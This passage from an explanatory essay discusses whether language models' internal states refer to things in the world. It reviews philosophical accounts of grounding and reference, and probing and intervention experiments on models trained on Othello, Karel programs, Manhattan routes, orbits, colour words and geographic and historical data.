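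The bare fact that the two models are identical isn't a strong objection, because anyone who accepts the Twin Earth example already accepts that identical models can refer to different things. Similarly, a perfect forgery of a banknote is worthless even though it is identical to a real one. It is harder to believe that training which changed nothing could have given a state a new function. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the training tested the state and kept it, as natural selection can preserve a trait without altering it. Søgaard himself thinks that plain language models and chatbots both refer, partly through their internal structure and partly through their connections with other speakers. He thinks internal structure is more important for colours, and chains of use for names.

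### Cameras, robots and checked answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. If their argument about feedback works, neither is necessary. To show that images aren't sufficient, they discuss CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with captions. They consider it a poor candidate for grounding because nothing in its training gives its states a function that involves the things in the photographs. In their 2026 post, they say that a model needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels.

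This is hard to reconcile with their argument about prediction. If keeping track of dogs can be the most efficient way to predict sentences about dogs, it should also be an efficient way to match captions with photographs of dogs, as CLIP was trained to do. A photograph also depends on the dog more directly than a sentence does, so it would be strange if a text-only chatbot's states could be about dogs but CLIP's couldn't.

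Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of a robot is more convincing. In a 2022 system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps, and separate components handle vision and movement. The engineers didn't train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so attaching the robot didn't change the functions of the model's internal states. Unlike Searle, Coelho Mollo and Millière think a robot body helps when the robot's successes and failures shape the model.

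Newer robots are closer to this. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series are single models that learn from images, instructions, the robot's joint positions and records of its movements. According to the 2026 post, some of their internal states survive training because they help the system choose actions with the right effects. A state that gives the wrong location for a cup makes the robot miss the cup, much as a frog might miss a fly.

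But this depends on how the robot learns. If training only rewards the robot for reproducing a human operator's recorded movements, its score depends on the recording and not on whether it picks up the cup, which is quite like predicting text. This similarity ends only when training depends on whether the robot picks up the cup. Even a robot trained this way would know about Madrid only from what people had written.

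Developers also train models that don't control robots on results that a computer can check, by running the programs the models write or comparing their answers to math problems with the known solutions. A program that crashes gets a bad score even if every rater would have liked it. There is therefore good reason to think that internal states that track what a program will do are about programs. But this training also doesn't help show that any internal state refers to Madrid, and it still depends on someone writing the tests correctly.

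A chatbot can also use tools after training, for example to look up the weather in Madrid. On a theory that relies on past selection, tool use gives the chatbot new information but not a new function. On Buckner's *forward-looking* theory, what a state represents depends on the system's own ability to detect, through errors in its predictions, that it has misrepresented the world. If this applies to language models, the case for reference is stronger for a chatbot that predicts rain in Madrid, checks a weather station and revises its answer than for one that can't check, even if their training was the same. The theory would also treat Søgaard's two identical models alike. But a model without tools can detect its errors only by comparing its predictions with more text, so Buckner's theory may be less favourable to text-trained models than one that counts feedback from raters.

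Tools also make it less clear what does the representing. An agent might store the address of a hotel in Madrid in a file, read it back an hour later and use it to book a taxi. During that hour, the address may not be in any of the model's vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts of such a system may acquire content in different ways, and leave open whether the content belongs to the model or to the whole system.

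### Solving the problem or getting around it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models don't solve the grounding problem but *circumvent* it, by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two ways in which a person can get an answer. She can read reliable sources and interpret them, or she can prompt a model and interpret its output. If h is her situation, including what she knows and wants to find out, write P_human(h) for the propositions that an ideal reader in her place could draw from the sources, and P_AI(h) for those she draws from the model's output. The output is sound if

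P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that every proposition she gets from the model is one that she could have got from the sources. Anything extra is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true.

An ambiguous prompt makes this harder, because people in different situations may type the same words. To be safe, the model should then assert only what belongs to P_human(h) for all of them. Someone going to Tbilisi and someone going to Atlanta might both ask for the highest mountain in Georgia, but they need different answers.

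Floridi and colleagues add an arrow from people to the world, representing experience, but none from the model to the world. They conclude that a model's apparent competence comes from human experience and practice. Their account is useful for deciding when to rely on a chatbot, but it can't show that the chatbot's states don't refer, because they assume from the start that the output gets its meaning from its readers. The last step of the model's route is the user's interpretation of its output, so the framework assigns no propositions to the output until a person has read it. A person can also learn about uranium from a book without the experience of it that the arrow would represent, although that person will have experienced other things.

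Floridi and colleagues agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière that a text-trained model's only connection with Madrid goes through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this explains how the model's states came to refer and is no reason to doubt that they do. If they are right, a model that circumvents the grounding problem by relying on people also solves it.

### Reference as a profile of uses

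Physicist Joo Yull Rhee accepts that models inherit a connection with the world from human language, but thinks this debate has too simple an idea of reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (June 2026) calls this idea *referential atomism*, the habit of treating reference as a line from one word to one thing. We can't look inside other people to see such lines, so we judge that someone is talking about Paris from how they use the word, whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, how they respond to correction, and whether they stay on the subject.

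Rhee therefore describes reference as a *profile*, a pattern of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and corrections that directs us to something. People's profiles include what they have seen and felt, while a model's contain only what left traces in text. Training turns those traces into numerical relations spread over many weights, where they overlap with the profiles of other things. The surrounding text determines which parts of a profile become active. Researchers have found internal features for particular people and places, which Rhee takes as indirect evidence for this account. Rhee claims only that models may have a derivative form of reference.

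The causal history of the word "Madrid" may explain why it stands for Madrid, but the profile helps explain how a model applies the right facts about the city to a particular sentence. The profile is less convincing as an account of what reference is, because the way we find out what someone is referring to needn't be what makes them refer to it. Luke, for example, refers to Peano with almost no profile for him. Rhee can answer that the chain of uses settles whom the name refers to, and that the profile explains how a person or a model uses the name. But then a rich profile isn't necessary for reference, even if it is necessary for saying anything sensible about Peano.

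Yona and colleagues found one neuron for both "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", which suggests that profiles overlap inside a model. If they do, there may be no state that is about Madrid and nothing else. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some of what models represent may be "alien", because a model may divide up the world in whatever way helps it to predict text or earn rewards. A state could then be about something real for which people have no word.

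## World models in board games, programs and street maps

Nobody can list every fact about Madrid and check which ones a language model's internal states encode, so researchers have trained small models on sequences from worlds they can describe completely, such as a board game or a street grid. These models work like language models and receive only strings of symbols. The researchers are looking for a *world model*, meaning internal states whose structure matches some part of the world and which the model uses to produce its output.

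### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small program that tries to read one property from a model's internal states. Suppose you want to know whether the states contain information about a certain tile of a game board. You run the model on many games, save its state after each move, and label each saved state with what is really on the tile: nothing, a black disc or a white disc. You then train the probe on most of these pairs and count its errors on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

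p = softmax(W h)

where h is the state, W is a table of numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns the three results into probabilities. A nonlinear probe uses a small neural network in place of W.

A probe's low error rate doesn't show that the model has computed what is on the tile. If the model's internal state were just a list of the moves so far, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of the game and compute the board from that list.

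In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own learning rather than from the model it reads. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags, which a probe can only do by memorising which word has which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success with the real tags is much weaker evidence about what ELMo's states encode.

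A weakness of this check is that it assumes nothing in the states helps with the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption, after a method that looked selective by other measures still got 74% of the random tags right.

Even a reliable probe shows only that the model's internal state contains the information, which the model may never use. Experimenters test whether the model uses it through *intervention*, changing the state directly and checking whether the output changes as expected. For example, they might edit a state so that the probe classifies a white disc as black. If the model still predicts the same moves, it does not use what the probe found to make its predictions.

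### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. To tell which moves are legal, you need to know the colour of every disc, which can depend on the whole game so far.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games that a program had generated from random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 tokens, one for each tile where a player had placed a disc. Four more discs are on the board from the start. The model received no rules and no description of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4.

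In new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing the training games can't explain this low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

Nonlinear probes could read the board from the model's states with an error rate of 1.7% per tile. When the same kind of probe read the states of an untrained network, which also preserve some information about the moves, the error rate was about 26%. Linear probes had error rates above 20% even on the trained model.

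Li and colleagues then edited the states so that a probe's output would show one disc as having changed colour. They compared the model's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted both the illegal moves it chose and the legal moves it left out. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In a second test, which used positions that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06. The model was therefore using the encoded board to choose its moves, even for boards that couldn't have occurred in its training data.

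The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify each tile as empty, black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify each tile as empty, "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for the earlier labels. The researchers could also change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the model's internal state at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position.

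In hindsight this makes sense, because the game lists never mention colours and the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. The result also supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that a model's categories may differ from those of the people studying it, although here the difference was small enough for someone to spot.

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board only partly explains how it chooses its moves. Late in the game, it often arrives at the right set of legal moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may be using a shortcut, since most of the remaining empty tiles are legal moves by then. But editing the board representation still changed its predictions late in the game.

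In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of model on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on all the generated games, each model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, but 3% to 6% of the time when it had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also looked for mappings that aligned one model's states with another's, without specifying which states belonged to the same position. The aligned states had similarities of 73% to 97%.

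They regard this as stronger evidence that models learn the layout of the board than earlier work provided. However, the similarity scores compare models with one another, not with a board. Each model had trained on only 20,000 games, and those that trained on generated games still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. So models can agree closely before they have learned to make legal moves reliably. The probes and interventions are better evidence that models learn the layout.

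Work cited in *Chess-World-Model* (2026) suggests that, like Othello-GPT, models trained on chess games have internal states that contain information about the board. These states also seem to contain information about the players' skill.

### A robot on a grid

Bender and Koller thought that a model trained only on Java code couldn't learn what the code does. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a simpler case. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program moves a robot around a grid and has it pick up or put down markers. Their training text contained 500,000 programs of six to ten operations each, such as "move" and "turnRight". Each program followed five starting grids and the five final grids it would produce from them. The text didn't include the grids between start and finish. Given new pairs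 of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

As the model wrote each operation, probes predicted from its states where the robot would be at that point, which way it would be facing, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The best probe averaged 82.3% on these three properties, and a linear probe averaged 63.2%. Since the best probe was nonlinear, it might have computed the properties itself, by extracting a record of the operations from the model's states and running the program.

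To check this, Jin and Rinard gave the operations new meanings. For example, "turnRight" now moved the robot forward, and "move" turned it left. They ran the same programs with the new meanings and trained new probes to read the results from the same states. If the states were only a record of the operations, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. But the best probe's accuracy fell to 76.1%, and a smaller nonlinear probe's fell from 79.1% to 66.7%. These differences are modest, but they suggest that the states contain more than a record of the operations.

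The experiment doesn't show that the model uses this information, because Jin and Rinard didn't edit its internal states to see whether it would write a different program. They did find that the probes became more accurate during training as the model wrote correct programs more often. The experiment also doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller, because the grids in the text serve the same purpose as the unit tests in Michael's reply to them, although the model was given no explanation of what the grids were for.

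### Taxis in Manhattan

A model can predict legal moves with little information about the world they are made in. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it has no information about the board.

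The researchers trained models on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. All three nearly always chose a legal next turn. The first model found the shortest route 97% of the time when given new origins and destinations.

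Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same turns should be open to both from then on. A perfect map would score 1 on this test. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. The researchers also drew a map from the random-walk model's routes. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that passed over other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, as often as the model made them, the map looked much more like Manhattan.

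The models also differed in how well they handled detours. When the researchers replaced one turn in a hundred with a random legal turn, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With one turn in ten replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model was much more robust, and 74% of its routes were valid even when three turns in four were random.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal states and concluded that it has an accurate map after all. They averaged its states at each intersection over many rides, then identified the taxi's position in new rides by finding the average closest to the model's current state. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections. In another test, they added the vector for an intersection to the model's state, gave the model a move, and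 checked which intersection's vector grew most. For 76.6% of streets, this was the intersection that the street leads to.

They also tried to "teleport" the taxi. They chose two intersections, each one move from the destination but in different directions, and edited the state at one to encode the other. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when the edit used vectors for random intersections.

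Beckmann and colleagues think the model makes mistakes because it sometimes encodes the wrong position on the map. The vectors for thousands of intersections share a fairly small number of dimensions, so they overlap. On unusually long journeys, the signal for the right intersection can become weaker than the signal for a wrong one, and the model then chooses a turn that is legal only at the wrong intersection. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the right intersection, the share of long journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

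This is good evidence that one can't infer a bad map from bad routes. It also weakens the comparison with randomly added errors, because the model's errors aren't random. But Beckmann and colleagues found no such map in the other two models:

| Training routes | Same place, same options (Vafa and colleagues) | Valid routes with 10% random turns (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections readable at least 90% of the time (Beckmann and colleagues) |
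|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

So the model that was best at finding the shortest route had a poor map. It presumably didn't need a better one, because shortest routes use only a small part of a map. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A model trained on randomly generated games passed their tests, while one trained on human championship games, where players avoid most legal moves, did badly.

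The quality of a model's map also depends on what the model is trained to predict. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that models trained on shortest routes treat equivalent routes more alike if they learn to predict several turns at once. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes training a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on random walks, probes found the right next intersection for 94.8% of moves with this method and 81.9% without it. Both models had learned from the same kind of routes, so a poor map isn't always due to something missing from the text.

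### Planets

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had discovered that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

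Researchers trained a model on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using a small number of correct examples. This should have been easy if the model's states already contained the quantities in Newton's law, but the predicted forces were inaccurate. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted these force predictions, and it found a different formula for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on a cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. When they gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions found Newton's law.

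Part of this test seems unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but mass barely affects the orbit, just as heavy and light stones fall at almost the same rate. A list of positions therefore contains little information about the mass, and even a model that had fully learned the law of gravity might have had to guess it. But the missing mass doesn't fully explain the model's error. A planet's mass stays the same throughout its orbit, so the predicted force should at least have weakened as the planet moved away from the sun.

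*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) finds that what a model learns about orbits depends on how many past positions it uses. With a long record of positions, a model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When the researchers limited it to two positions, it developed states that matched Newton's account. Two successive positions are enough to work out a planet's speed and direction, but not to fit an ellipse directly. Both methods predict orbits well, so we can't tell from a model's accuracy which one it has learned.

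Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello in their 2025 study. When they trained models further to predict the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but usually allowed the same next moves as the real one. They conclude that the models group boards by which moves are legal. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections that allow the same turns have similar vectors. But the taxi model could still distinguish those intersections, so grouping by legal moves doesn't rule out a detailed map. The grouping may even help the model choose legal turns, because if it confuses two similar intersections, the turn it chooses will often be legal anyway.

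### What a sequence can reveal

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the view that a system trained on form alone can only combine forms that tend to occur together. It was trained only on sequences of moves, but its internal states encode the unseen board that determined those sequences, and it uses these states to choose its moves.

The Othello-GPT result counts against Bender's claim that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the world, at least if she thinks that training on form alone can't produce one. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller's separate conclusion about meaning, since they could say that Othello-GPT has learned more about form.

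A learner can recover only facts that affect the sequences it is trained on. In Othello, the list of moves determines the board exactly. English text determines much less about what it describes. "I bought some apples" doesn't specify how many apples there are or where the speaker put them, and it may be false. People also choose what to write for a purpose, so their writing is more like championship games or shortest routes than like random moves. But there is far more English text to learn from, and it covers the same facts from many points of view.

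Othello tokens also differ from words in that naming a tile can itself make a move, as when two people play without a board. Writing "apple" doesn't put an apple on a table. To predict a game, a model only has to track what earlier tokens did, whereas most words are about things that existed before anyone mentioned them.

### Is the state about a board?

A match in structure isn't enough to make a state represent a board, as with the ten runners and the ten mountains. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams argues that a match can help make a state represent something only if the system responds to the relevant relations among its states and its success depends on how good the match is. A chance match between a frog's brain and the asteroids in another galaxy fails the second condition, because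 the frog's survival doesn't depend on it.

Othello-GPT seems to meet both conditions. Its predictions change when researchers edit the board represented in its internal states, and it would choose illegal moves if that board were wrong. So its connection with Othello is much closer than the frog's connection with the asteroids. But its success would depend just as much on that board matching anything else with the same structure as Othello.

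The Othello board provides a small-scale example of Putnam's permutation argument. If we swap the letter and number in every tile's name, the token for C5 stands for E3 and vice versa. This reflects the board across a diagonal, but the four starting discs still make the same pattern and every legal game is still legal. A model therefore could not work out which reading is correct, even from 20 million games.

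The sequences Othello-GPT was trained on could also describe newspaper subscriptions on an estate of 64 houses, arranged in eight rows of eight. Two newspapers take turns signing up a new house. When a sign-up traps a line of the rival's subscribers between two of the newspaper's own, the trapped houses switch newspapers. If the estate starts with four subscribers arranged like Othello's opening discs, and every sign-up must trap at least one house, a list of the new subscribers will look exactly like the record of an Othello game. A model trained on such lists could end up with the same weights as Othello-GPT.

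In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a model on ordinary Othello and on a version with the same rules but scrambled tokens for the tiles. The directions that encoded the two boards seemed unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After a rotation that aligned them as well as possible, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. When the researchers gave the model a game in one version and rotated the model's internal states, it predicted the corresponding moves in the other version almost perfectly. The model had apparently learned one structure and used it for both versions, so that structure can't be what makes a state about one version and not the other.

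The origin of the training data could explain the difference. The states are about Othello if the data came from Othello games, and about houses if the data came from the estate. An externalist would explain in the same way why "water" refers to different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth.

But the version of Othello-GPT with the most accurate internal board has the weaker historical connection to real boards. It learned from games generated by a program, in which nobody ever placed a disc. The version trained on championship games has a better claim to that connection, but even the most accurate probe misread 9.4% of its tiles, and it made illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

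One could reply that Othello doesn't need a physical board. Two people can play it in their heads, and their thoughts are then about the position in the game rather than physical pieces. On this view, the first model's states could be about positions in the same sense. This seems the most plausible answer for a game, but it makes the estate harder to distinguish from Othello, because the newspapers' contest would have the same positions.

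It also doesn't help with Manhattan, since an intersection isn't a position in an abstract game. If a city on Twin Earth had the same street plan, routes through it could have produced the same taxi model. Its accurate map would fit both cities equally well. If the model's states are about Manhattan's intersections and not the other city's, this must be because Vafa and colleagues took the routes from a map of Manhattan.

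## Colours, places and dates inside language models

Unlike the taxi model, large language models learn from ordinary text, and few of the people who wrote it were trying to describe a map. But people write about many things researchers can measure, such as how similar two colours look, where a city is, or when a queen died. So researchers can check whether a model's internal states for "red", "Madrid" or "Cleopatra" match the measurements.

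### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, text-trained models from 2018 to 2020 that are very small by current standards. They compared the models' vectors for colour words with CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. They placed the words in this space using a survey in which people had named 330 colour samples, and kept the 18 most common words.

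The researchers put each colour word into 366 sentences like "the skirt is red" and averaged the model's states into one vector per word. They then checked whether pairs of words with similar vectors stood for colours that look similar. They ranked the pairs by each kind of similarity and compared the rankings on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23. The match was fairly weak, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. They also fitted a linear mapping from the vectors to the colours. At best, it explained 76% of the variation in the colours for BERT and 78% for ELECTRA, after they subtracted what the same method achieved with shuffled colours.

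A much simpler program, fastText, did nearly as well as the language models. It gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, and these vectors scored 0.23 on the first test and 72% on the second. Plain statistics about which words occur near each other scored 70% to 72% on the second test. So most of this information about colour is available from how often words appear together, and it's hard to tell how much the language models add.

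Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, ran something closer to Michael's thought experiment, in which the octopus learns what "lavender" stands for after seeing examples of a few other colours. They used GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models. Each example in the prompt paired a word with either a colour's RGB code, such as (255, 0, 0) for "red", or a grid of 0s containing a single 1, such as one with the 1 in the top right corner for "northeast". The models then had to name colours or directions that the examples had left out. The prompt might include "north" and "east" but test "south" and "west", or include mostly shades of red but test navy blue.

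GPT-3's first answer was right for 30% of the new compass directions, compared with 13% for picking one of the eight at random. One of its first three answers was right 60% of the time. For colours, its first answer was right 23% of the time, and one of its first three was right 34% of the time. Both colour results are well above chance with 367 names to choose from, although the scoring was lenient, and "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on the directions.

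GPT-3 could have memorised some of the answers, because many web pages list colours with their codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the whole arrangement. For example, "north" went with a 1 on the right of the grid, and every other direction moved round with it. GPT-3 did almost as well, scoring 29% for directions and 21% for colours. When they assigned the words at random, its scores fell to 8% and 11%, so it must have been using what it had learned about how the words relate.

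The rotated grids also illustrate Putnam's permutation argument. GPT-3 fitted "north" to the top of the grid about as well as to the right, so the relations it used don't determine which way is north, only where the other directions are once someone has supplied one or two. If "north" already referred to north in GPT-3's output before it saw any examples, something other than these relations must explain why.

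### Latitude, longitude and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released that year. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from their internal states. Other probes read the years in which 37,539 historical figures died.

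They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the real values that the predictions account for. It is 1 if every prediction is right, and 0 if the predictions are no better than giving every place the average location. On names the probes had not seen, the largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of them obscure. It scored 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, and 0.75 for the publication dates of newspaper headlines. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

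Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a probe's high score doesn't prove that the model contains a map. If Llama 2 only had a separate signal for each country, a probe could learn from its training examples where each country is and place every city in the middle of the right one, so the geography would be in the probe and not in the model. To test this, they left one country out of the training data and then tested the probe on places in that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, where guessing would give 0.5. The probes tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. When they left a century out of the training data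 for probes that predict when people died, the error hardly changed.

They also found single neurons that responded to places or dates. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they fixed one "time neuron" at different values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film and book came out. Changing the neuron's value changed the predicted decade in all three cases. This is direct evidence, though from only three examples, that the model uses information about time to produce its answers.

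### How word counts encode geography

Researchers had recovered rough maps from text long before Llama 2. In *Language encodes geographical information* (2009), Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities using latent semantic analysis, which represents words by the passages they occur in. People mention Madrid with Toledo more often than with Toronto, so how often two names occur together roughly indicates how close the places are. In 2012 Louwerse and Nick Benesh did something similar for Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

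Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how such maps arise. They start from a quantity close to

log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of finding each word at all. The result is positive if the words occur together more often than they would by chance. For two months, it depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, so January is related to March about as strongly as April is to June. If you write out these numbers for all twelve months, each row of the table is the same as the row above, shifted along by one. The main patterns in any table like this are waves. Simple word vectors are a compressed version of the table, so the vector for month number t has two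 large components proportional to

cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12)

These put the twelve months in a circle. Years don't repeat, so the same reasoning puts them along a curve and predicts that a linear probe can read their dates. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in simple word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal states of a large language model.

The months still formed a circle even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two of them. Many other words vary with the time of year. July and August, for example, still resemble each other because both occur near words for summer things. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes how models arrange general and specific concepts to the same kind of co-occurrence statistics.

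Some of Llama 2's map could come from word counts. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, had found only limited geographical information in smaller models. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test simple word vectors on their own, much larger set of places, but Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of fixed vectors for its words and trained the same kind of probe. R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for years of death. Surprising clues to longitude included British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", which had vectors closer to those of places further east, and the names of American universities, which had vectors closer to those of places further west.

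Averaging words can't distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also used vectors that belong to particular Wikipedia articles. These come from the words around links to an article and from the other articles it is linked with. For places and people that have such a vector, the results were:

| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error for places | R² for year of death | Typical error for deaths |
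|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The typical error is the median, so half the predictions were closer than this.

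Barenholtz emphasises that the article vectors match Pythia's R² on places and Llama 2's on deaths, although no network processes the names. This seriously challenges anyone who takes a high R² as proof of a world model. But the article vectors have an advantage because someone has already worked out which place or person each name refers to, while a language model has to do this itself. R² also hides the fact that Pythia is usually more accurate on places. Its typical error is less than half that of the article vectors, so it must also make some very large errors to end up with a similar R².

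A high R² also requires less geographical knowledge than it seems to. Guessing the average location of each place's country would give an R² of at least 0.96. Within a country, the Llama 2 probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true latitudes and 0.23 with the true longitudes. Barenholtz concludes that most of the language models' advantage is in sorting places into the right country and people into the right century, which richer word associations could presumably do too.

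However, another of Barenholtz's results suggests that Llama 2 represents locations within countries better than these correlations indicate. Barenholtz removed from the model's states everything a linear method could use to identify the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, presumably because the probe was no longer fitted mainly to differences between countries. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed what averaged word vectors could predict, so Llama 2 has some information about where places are within a country that those vectors lack.

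Sorting places by country also does not show that a system has no map, since people do it too. Reno, Nevada, is west of San Diego, California, but many people assume it is further east because most of Nevada is east of California. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) cites evidence that people finding their way around rely heavily on associations rather than on measured distances.

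### What would show that a model does more

Barenholtz claims only that probe scores like these can't show that language models have world models, not that the models lack them. The model tested was the smallest version of Llama 2, which is now old, so newer and larger models may do better. To find out, researchers would need tests that a model can't pass using word associations alone.

One test leaves out whole continents when training the probe. Every system in Barenholtz's study then did worse than guessing the average location. The test is severe because a linear rule fitted to four continents has to extrapolate to the fifth, and it could fail even if the model had an accurate map in a different coordinate system. The language models did slightly better with whole periods of history left out. Llama 2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the simple vectors scored below zero.

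Made-up places would be a cleaner test. Suppose one text reads "Belora is north of Madrid" and another reads "Madrid is north of Belora". Both sentences contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical, and no earlier text associates "Belora" with anything. If a probe trained on real cities put Belora on the correct side of Madrid in each case, the model would have to be inferring its location from what the sentence says.

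Interventions can show whether the model uses the location. Researchers could edit the internal state for Madrid so that a probe places it near Spain's border with Portugal, and then ask the model whether Madrid is closer to Valencia or Lisbon. Madrid is actually closer to Valencia, but a model that uses the edited location should answer "Lisbon". It should also give a slightly later time for sunset and a different driving time to Barcelona. A model that represented only the country should not change its answers, because the edit leaves Madrid in Spain. If a single edit changed all these answers consistently, that would be strong evidence that the model uses something like a map. If it changed only the answer about Lisbon, the state would have a narrower use.

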